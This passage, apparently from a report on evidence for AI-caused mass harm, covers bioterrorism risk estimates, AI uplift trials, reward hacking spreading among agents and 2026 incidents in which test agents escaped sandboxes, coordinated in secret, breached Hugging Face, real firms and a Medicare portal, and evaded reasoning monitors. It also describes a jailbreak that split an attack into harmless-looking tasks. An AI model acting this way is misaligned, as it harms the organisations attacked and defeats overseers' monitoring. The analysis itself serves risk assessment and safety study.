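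The strength of this argument depends on the *reference class*, the set of past events used to estimate how likely a new one is. A simple rule, due to the mathematician Laplace, says that if something has happened in none of $n$ trials, its chance in the next trial is $1/(n+2)$. With a thousand past technologies in the class, the chance that the next one ends humanity is about 0.1%. If only nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are similar enough to count, it is 25%. Neither number is a serious forecast, but the gap between them shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of class. The record is also subject to a selection effect, because people could not observe a history in which humanity had already gone extinct.

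Even so, the fact that humanity has survived every earlier technology is some evidence against extinction, partly because it fits RAND's reasons for doubting that AI could kill everyone. It is very weak evidence against deaths in the millions, because artillery, aircraft, railways and factories helped kill some 90 million people in the World Wars.

Technology's role in mass deaths can be overstated. The armies of the Three Kingdoms killed enormous numbers of people without modern weapons, and medicine has saved far more people than poison gas has killed. The use of tanks in a war does not prove that tanks caused the deaths. Cirillo and Taleb point to a change that matters more than any single weapon. A war in ancient Italy could not hurt anyone in Australia, whereas connected societies with modern arsenals could now destroy themselves everywhere. The relevant question for AI is how many deaths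 it would add to those that would have happened anyway.

### A worked estimate: AI and the lone bioterrorist

Counting past attacks is almost useless for estimating the risk of bioterrorism. Biological attacks by terrorists killed nine people in total between 1970 and 2019, five of them in the 2001 anthrax letters. This could mean that such attacks really are close to harmless, or that losses are heavy-tailed and no very large attack happened to fall in those 50 years. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025), who works at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, tries to avoid this problem by breaking the event into stages that have better evidence. He considers only the threat of an individual or very small group making a virus and starting an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people.

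His model multiplies six inputs:

$$\text{expected deaths per year} = A \times L \times O \times R \times E \times D$$

The first four inputs differ between people with laboratory-biology PhDs, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else who could afford the equipment. Arrows mark the inputs that change if AI becomes good enough at coaching people.

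| Input | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A*: number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| *L*: share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| *O*: share of those who would also succeed outside test conditions | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| *R*: attempts per million capable people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

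For all three groups, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic (*E*) is 20%, and the number of deaths if it does (*D*) is 2.5 million.

*A* comes from degree statistics, and *D* from data on natural epidemics, including those studied by Marani and colleagues. For *L*, Righetti combined a survey of experts and superforecasters with an estimate of how long would-be attackers persevere. He based that estimate on past terrorist plots and checked it against how long people stick to diets and gym memberships. He assumes that about a third of those who put in a month's effort would last three months, and 8% would last a year.

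Without AI help, the table gives about 20,000 capable PhDs, 52,000 STEM graduates and 52,000 others. Multiplying each group by its willingness to attack and adding the results gives a 0.8% chance of an attack per year. The chance of an epidemic is a fifth of that, or 0.16%. With AI help, the number of capable people passes a million, the chance of an attack rises to 5.7%, and the chance of an epidemic rises to 1.1%. Righetti's own figures for an epidemic, 0.15% and 1.0%, differ slightly because they are medians from simulations that draw each input from a range.

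He calculates that expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These are averages. In about 99 years out of 100 no such epidemic would start, and in the remaining year one might kill millions. He also assumes that nobody adds new safeguards, and he leaves out states and organised groups.

The ranges are very wide. With AI help, Righetti's 90% interval for the annual chance of an epidemic runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower medians, with the risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. They had read his draft first, so their agreement only weakly confirms his estimates.

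The result depends most on *R*, the willingness to attack. The model only multiplies its inputs, so doubling any of them for every group doubles the answer, and an input matters more the further it could plausibly move. Righetti varied two inputs for STEM graduates alone. Raising their laboratory success to 10% left expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising their willingness to one attempt per million brought expected deaths to as many as about 33,000, and raising both brought them above 100,000. He raised willingness by a factor of 33 and laboratory success by a factor of 10. The larger increase in willingness is fair because his uncertainty about it among STEM graduates spans a factor of a hundred. In the headline calculation above, AI help would raise the annual risk to 0.7% instead of 1.1% if willingness stayed at its original level.

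Severity is the other big source of uncertainty, because rare, very large epidemics strongly affect the average. Most of the epidemic data that Righetti consulted imply an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million cuts this to between 0.4 and 1.1 million. In a further scenario, where AI also helps to discover new viruses, the annual chance of an epidemic rises only to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000 a year, mainly because the epidemics are worse.

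Researchers can give novices an AI system and measure how well they do in the laboratory, but it is much harder to measure how many people are willing to carry out an attack. Public records show about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or one every three years, yet some of the specialists Righetti interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend such an attack.

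## Controlled experiments: whether AI makes mass harm easier

Righetti assumes that with AI coaching, about ten times as many people without a biology PhD could make a virus. Experiments can test whether AI helps people that much.

An *uplift trial* works much like a drug trial. Researchers recruit volunteers and randomly choose who gets the AI system. Both groups attempt the same task, and assessors score the results without knowing who had the AI. Random assignment should make the groups about equal in talent, schooling and persistence, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the AI. The comparison group usually has internet access, since an attacker without AI would have it too.

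*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that people use "uplift" both for dangerous gains in ability and for harmless ones. It recommends stating which AI system a trial tests, what outcome it measures and for which people, and what it uses as a comparison. The claim that "AI gives uplift in biology", for example, leaves out most of these details.

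### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.) Active Site, a non-profit, ran the trial in the summer of 2025, and Righetti was one of the paper's senior authors. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

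Participants worked without human guidance on tasks that model the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but there were so few successes that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial found no significant difference, but this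 doesn't show that AI doesn't help.

The secondary results suggest that AI may help modestly. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised that analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the registered one.

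The upper limit of 2.62 is well below the tenfold rise in Righetti's scenario. The two numbers measure different things, because Righetti was estimating who could eventually make a virus and the trial lasted eight weeks. Still, the result is fair evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not yet coach people as well as the models in his scenario.

Those models are now old, since participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived only near the end. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks. They looked at a stage of the DNA task that needs only analysis on a screen. According to the original records, 56 people in the AI group got this stage right but only 12 of them finished the task, so most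 seemed to have failed at the lab work. The notebooks showed that only 29 had a plan that could succeed. Counting only those 29, the success rate for the lab work was as high as 41%, instead of 21%.

Wrong advice from the models caused some of the participants' problems, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Nobody can know whether the participants with bad plans would have failed at the lab work even with good ones, but a repeat of the trial with current models could well find a larger effect.

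Even a participant who completed every task would have been a long way from killing anyone. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to join the stages into one project. An attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials, and complete the whole project without those simplifications, all without attracting attention and using a dangerous pathogen. The disease would then have to spread, and Righetti thinks it would do so after one release in five. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks or recruit someone with training.

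### Why written tests give a different answer

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (2025) covers practical problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to an organiser of the Active Site trial, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026). Participants in that trial who had access to o3 completed the core tasks no more often than those who had only the internet.

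Newer models score higher still. In Anthropic's April 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, summarized in *Section 2*, the model scored 57% on the virology test and the human experts scored 22%. AI also helps novices with written problems. In an experiment described in the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate on eight sets of written biology problems as novices with only the internet.

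The simplest explanation for the disagreement is that a written test leaves out the physical work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the virology test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish, and that it excludes explicitly hazardous material. In the trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

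Answering a test question is also easier than solving the same problem in a lab, because an expert has already noticed the problem and described it in the right terms. A novice in a lab has to do both alone, and then judge whether the model's answer makes sense. METR's post points out that a trial measures the model together with the user's skill at using it. Of the participants with AI, 40% never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Better training might have helped them, though participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

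Models themselves have weaknesses when the problem is untidy. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records of real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the scoring criteria, which were based on the laboratories' actual decisions. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge but failed to apply it. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* raises a similar concern, that tests built on charts and images from published papers may miss the ambiguity of daily laboratory work. Working scientists seem to meet the same limit. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help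 from it in the laboratory.

The written tests are still relevant. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. Their examples concern what the models can explain, and the Active Site trial suggests that explanation is not enough for most beginners. But a determined attacker with some training differs from a paid student. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Half the trial's participants came from biological fields, and the team found no clear sign that AI gave more help to those with more biology experience, though it could check this only for the cell-growing task. The trial excluded people with real laboratory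 training, and METR's post calls for new trials with experts.

### Trials of planning in 2026

Developers have begun to test more skilled people, though only on written work. The system card Anthropic released with Claude Mythos Preview describes two uplift trials in which participants wrote plans or protocols. Biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. According to *Section 2*, protocols written with the new model had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the graders found no plan that was both much improved by AI and likely to succeed.

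Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. In June 2026 it treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold. It judged that the model had not reached the higher one, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reported the same judgments on both thresholds in September. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that November's model was also below the higher threshold, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

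A larger study of beginners, led by researchers at Amazon, found less benefit from AI. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 people with little or no relevant training wrote plans for fictional attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI. The study counted a gain as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people started from nothing and when they revised an existing plan. Only the gain for radiological plans met that standard, and biological plans improved least. Amazon then retrained the model and strengthened its filters, after which it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

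Nobody carried out any of these plans, so the grades are specialists' guesses about what would have happened. Safeguards are a further obstacle for attackers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the public version, Fable, has biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and that organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Many trials remove such safeguards to measure what the model could do, so their results apply to an attacker who has already got past them.

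### How AI agents behave

Harm could also come from an AI system that nobody is trying to misuse. Many companies now run teams of *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether agents in such teams learn to cheat from one another. *Reward hacking* is cheating by exploiting a flaw in the grading to earn a passing score instead of doing the work.

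Each agent had to write a program that would pass a set of tests, but one test was faulty and correct code failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code to get past the faulty test. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated this way. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

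Vaid then showed agents the identical cheat and changed only its label. When the label said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, the share of agents who copied it fell from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them also cheated. From seeing a cheat, agents seem to learn a method that works as well as what the team tolerates.

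In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted a single persistent cheat. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The ranking of models may not hold elsewhere, since in another experiment Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

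Cheating on a programming exercise hurts nobody. A similar cheat could cause a disaster only if the code controlled something important, such as a hospital's drug orders, and both the later checks and the people in charge missed the fault. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. But they do undermine a common safety argument that a model which behaves well alone will behave well in a team, and that rejecting bad work is enough to contain it.

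Cheating matters more if agents also hide it. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a second AI system monitored a model's written reasoning and caught it cheating. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the model's training. Under strong pressure to score well, the model kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer showed that it intended to.

Developers therefore test whether their models will undermine the people and programs that supervise them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. (*Misalignment* means aims or habits that conflict with the developer's intentions.) In its September card, Anthropic rates the remaining risk as low rather than very low.

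A model that tried to sabotage its supervisors would still have to get past monitoring, restricted computing environments and reviews of its code. Anthropic thinks these would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment it knows about, but is less confident that they would if it has missed a pervasive kind. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and a model that recognises a test might behave well only while it is being tested. This makes a test that finds no misbehaviour harder to interpret than a biology trial in which students fail at the laboratory work, because the students have no reason to fail deliberately.

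### How far a result should move a reader

Bayes's rule gives the credence a person should have in a hypothesis $H$ after seeing evidence $E$:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not-}H)\,P(\text{not-}H)}$$

Suppose a reader in early 2025 thought there were only two possibilities, equally likely: that AI triples a novice's odds of completing the three laboratory tasks, or that it makes no difference. If AI tripled the odds, the trial had a 73% chance of detecting it, and so a 27% chance of a null result. If AI made no difference, a null result had about a 95% chance, because the usual standard allows a false alarm one time in twenty. After the null result, her credence in the tripling should be

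$$\frac{0.27 \times 0.5}{0.27 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.5} \approx 0.22$$

A significant positive result would have raised her estimate to 94%. If the first possibility had been a doubling of the odds, which the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting, the null result would have lowered her estimate from 50% to 40%, and a positive result would have raised it to 88%. A positive result from a small trial should therefore change a reader's estimate much more than a null result.

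The null result is even weaker evidence about today's models. Suppose there is only an even chance that the 2025 models tripled the odds if current models do. Then, if current models triple the odds, the chance of a null result in 2025 was 61%, the average of 27% (if the 2025 models also tripled the odds) and 95% (if they made no difference). If current models make no difference, the older ones presumably made none either, so the chance of a null result was 95%, as before. Her credence that current models triple the odds should therefore fall only from 50% to 39%.

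When forecasters revise their estimates of laboratory skill, they revise the probability of an epidemic by less, presumably because better skills would not make more people want to start one. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before and after the trial. The respondents' median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would succeed. When they learned that the true figure was 5%, their median probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. They would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

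## Observed incidents: what AI systems in use have done

The agents in Vaid's experiments cheated on an exercise that could not hurt anyone. But in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into computers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts developers' AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to a test. Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion, began to contain it and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruders were its own models.

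### The Hugging Face breach

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well models can hack. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test, but the agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they got around both restrictions. They left messages for one another on an internal system, shared discoveries and divided up the work. Over several days they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its customers' data.

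The agents gained nothing by it. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages, 93% were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they kept going because the published version of the test also checks how a model found its answer, although OpenAI's version did not.

OpenAI missed early chances to stop them. One of its teams saw an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in July did not know how significant that was. OpenAI has monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

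### Claude models on the open internet

The news from OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In each case Anthropic had asked the model to attack a fictional target and told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The model did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests.

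- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and carried on after its written reasoning had identified the company as real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package in the public library from which Python programmers install code. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
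- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything. In August it found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

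In July, Anthropic put most of the blame on the faulty set-up, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September, it took a harsher view of the models. It had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and given it clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two kinds of misalignment: a tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence and a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. It adds that the models never tried to hide what they had done and never pursued a goal beyond the exercise.

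The change of view is a reason to be cautious about other first reports, since developers usually write them quickly and about their own products. An open connection also cannot be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a further incident, which the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

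### Smaller cases and late discoveries

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI set up a public page for cases in which its models had acted without permission. The page listed 19 by mid-October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June, and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, which OpenAI rated critical, a model got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". In October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

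The case with the largest political effect was in Australia, where an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, and then revealed that the agent had reached both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Three other government systems may also have been compromised (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable, and complained that OpenAI had taken far too long to report it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the government's own delays through officials' emails and texts.

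OpenAI's list is incomplete. Outside researchers found that its agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki, starting in mid-May. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI had known for weeks and said it had not disclosed the case because it resembled others it had already described. Fortune (2026) reported in September that researchers had traced the agents to a dozen more websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher. In early October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said there were more cases to disclose, but none as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*).

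Counts of incidents therefore depend heavily on who looks and who publishes. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from OpenAI. These numbers don't show that Claude misbehaves seven times as often as OpenAI's models, or that companies missing from the list have no incidents. For the same reason, the cluster of cases in May and June 2026 may partly reflect where OpenAI searched.

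Nearly all the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic have described in detail also happened during training or testing, often with safeguards switched off. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers use. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but less so about the developers' own laboratories, where the most capable models run first.

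### Deliberate attacks

Human attackers have used AI systems too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had detected a spying campaign two months earlier, which it attributed with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got into a small number of them. The attackers got past Claude's safety training by pretending to work for a security firm and splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

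Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions. It also found that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, which forced the attackers to check its results. These figures come only from Anthropic, which published few technical details that outsiders could use to test them. If they are roughly right, AI reduced the labour a skilled group needed for a large campaign, but they do not show that AI gave the group abilities that a well-funded intelligence service lacked.

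AI has also sped up the search for the flaws that such attacks exploit. By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded that year, over twice as many as in all of 2025. Clubic reports in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that the share of flaws attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

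The steady share is partly good news, because many new discoveries could have helped attackers more than defenders. But at a constant 1.4%, doubling the total also doubles the number of exploited flaws, from fewer than 700 in a year with under 50,000 vulnerabilities to about 1,400 in a year with 100,000. Attackers may also start exploiting some of the flaws recorded in 2026 later. The number of flaws is a poor measure of harm, since one flaw in widely used hospital software could matter more than a thousand in obscure programs.

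### Has any event reached the threshold?

None of these incidents is known to have killed anyone. No public estimate puts the damage from any of them near $1 billion, the figure in the state laws, let alone $100 billion, the LEAP panel's threshold for a major harm event. The NotPetya malware and the CrowdStrike update did far more damage than any of them, and neither involved a misbehaving AI agent.

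The best candidate for an exception is the Israeli army's reported use of an AI system called Lavender in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that the army had used it to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The magazine's sources said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools for human analysts. If the deaths that followed were counted as AI-driven, the total would have passed 50 long ago. Most people would instead attribute them to the commanders who ordered the strikes, and the definition does not specify how large a part AI must play.

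Deaths that occur one at a time do not count towards the threshold either. Several families have sued OpenAI and other chatbot companies over the suicides of relatives, but each death is a separate event. A product used by a billion people could in principle contribute to hundreds of deaths a year without causing a major harm event.

With those two reservations, no recorded event has reached 50 deaths or $100 billion in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

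### What four years without a disaster can show

The simplest way to interpret this record is a *Poisson model*, which assumes that events happen independently at a constant average rate. If the rate is $\lambda$ per year, the chance of seeing no events in $T$ years is

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

Statisticians often reject a rate if it would have given the observed record less than a 5% chance. Setting $e^{-4\lambda} = 0.05$ gives

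$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{4} \approx 0.75$$

The record rules out, at the 95% confidence level, an average of more than about 0.75 major harm events a year, or three every four years. Any lower rate fits the record better, so 0.75 is not the best estimate.

| Major harm events per year, on average | Chance of none in four years |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03% |
| 0.75 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 37% |
| 0.04 | 85% |
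| 0.01 | 96% |

Anyone who expected two AI disasters per year after ChatGPT's release was wrong, but the record gives little basis for choosing between lower rates. The LEAP panel's median probability of 62% for a major harm event by 2050 corresponds to a constant rate of about 0.04 a year, or one event every 25 years. Both a forecaster who accepts that rate and a sceptic who thinks it is a quarter as high should have expected no such event in the first four years, so neither has much reason to change their view.

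The assumption that the rate is constant is also doubtful. The chatbots of 2023 could not have broken into Hugging Face, so the absence of major harm in their time is weak evidence about agents that can. If only the past year is relevant, the same calculation gives an upper limit of three major harm events a year. The rate could also be falling, if companies and governments are improving their defences faster than the systems gain dangerous abilities. We can't tell whether it is rising or falling from four years without a major harm event.

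The record is even weaker evidence about larger disasters. No global catastrophe has happened either, so the 95% upper limit on their rate is also 0.75 a year. Nobody believes the rate is anywhere near that high, so the record doesn't rule out any rate that anyone has defended.

### Two readings of near misses

Since the record contains no such disasters, people use *near misses* as evidence. These are events that might have ended in great harm but did not, though the same event can support opposite conclusions.

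The near misses can be read as evidence that defences work. Hugging Face caught the intruders itself. The Python library's security system removed the package that Mythos 5 had uploaded. Some of OpenAI's agents read the plans on the message board and refused to take part. When one agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another told it not to without explicit consent. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. After each breach, the companies closed the gap that had allowed it, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested new safeguards.

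The incidents can also be read as warnings of worse to come. OpenAI itself calls the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot". Pieces of insulating foam struck NASA's space shuttles on many launches without causing a disaster, and NASA came to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. In January 2003, a piece of foam damaged *Columbia*'s wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven people on board. The earlier flights had survived partly because of where the foam happened to hit.

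A calculation like the one above doesn't resolve the disagreement. If each of OpenAI's 19 published cases had the same independent chance $q$ of becoming a disaster, $q$ could be as high as 15% and there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no disasters, since $0.85^{19} \approx 0.05$. But the cases were not independent, because related models caused many of them within a few weeks. They also weren't equally dangerous. In one case, a model downloaded hospital-bed statistics, which was not going to kill anyone.

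It is useful to ask what stopped each incident and whether it would work again. One research model stopped attacking once it recognised that its target was a real company. This may have been luck rather than successful alignment, because the model kept attacking in most of the reruns that Anthropic started from earlier points in the episode. The automatic removal of the Python package is better evidence that safeguards can limit harm, because the defence was already in place, although 15 systems ran the code before the package was removed.

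Monitoring has had mixed results. OpenAI can turn on monitors that would have caught its agents, but it had not done so. When Anthropic tested its new monitors for reading a model's reasoning on the Mythos 5 incident, they missed it because they too treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. Anthropic's separate live blocking monitors did reliably catch such behaviour. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its classifiers for known chemical and biological weapons that had lasted eleven months before it noticed. No incident had revealed the gap. If nobody misused the models in that period, the classifiers were not the only reason.

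The harm also stayed small partly because the agents had limited aims. OpenAI's agents were trying to get test answers. They had administrator access to several of Hugging Face's clusters and might have done much more damage with a different goal. Even so, Hugging Face is a company that hosts datasets, so the breach was close to a serious commercial disaster but much further from causing 50 deaths. It is strong evidence that agents can defeat good technical controls over several days without human direction, a step that many accounts of loss of control require. It is weak evidence about later steps, such as keeping control once people have noticed and started to switch machines off.

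### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR examined that larger danger in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the claim as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

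Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. Their conclusion is a judgement by informed outsiders, not a direct measurement of the risk, but it still affects how to interpret the near misses. Good defences would still be in place against a more capable model, but if the risk is low mainly because models have limited capabilities, each improvement in the models removes some of the protection unless alignment and safeguards also improve.

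In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe through faster AI research, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for that danger. By then Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5.2 followed the same month.

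## Forecasts: how likely experts and forecasters think great harm is

METR's reviewers judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low, but they did not put a number on it. Since 2022 other researchers have asked hundreds of people for numbers. They usually report the *median*, the middle answer when the answers are ranked. A median probability of 62% means that about half of the respondents gave a higher figure and half a lower one, not that 62% of them expect the event.

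### Extinction and catastrophe in the first tournaments

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 169 participants: 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and related dangers. They wrote down their forecasts and reasons, then discussed and revised them in teams. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so on long-range questions they used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will answer.

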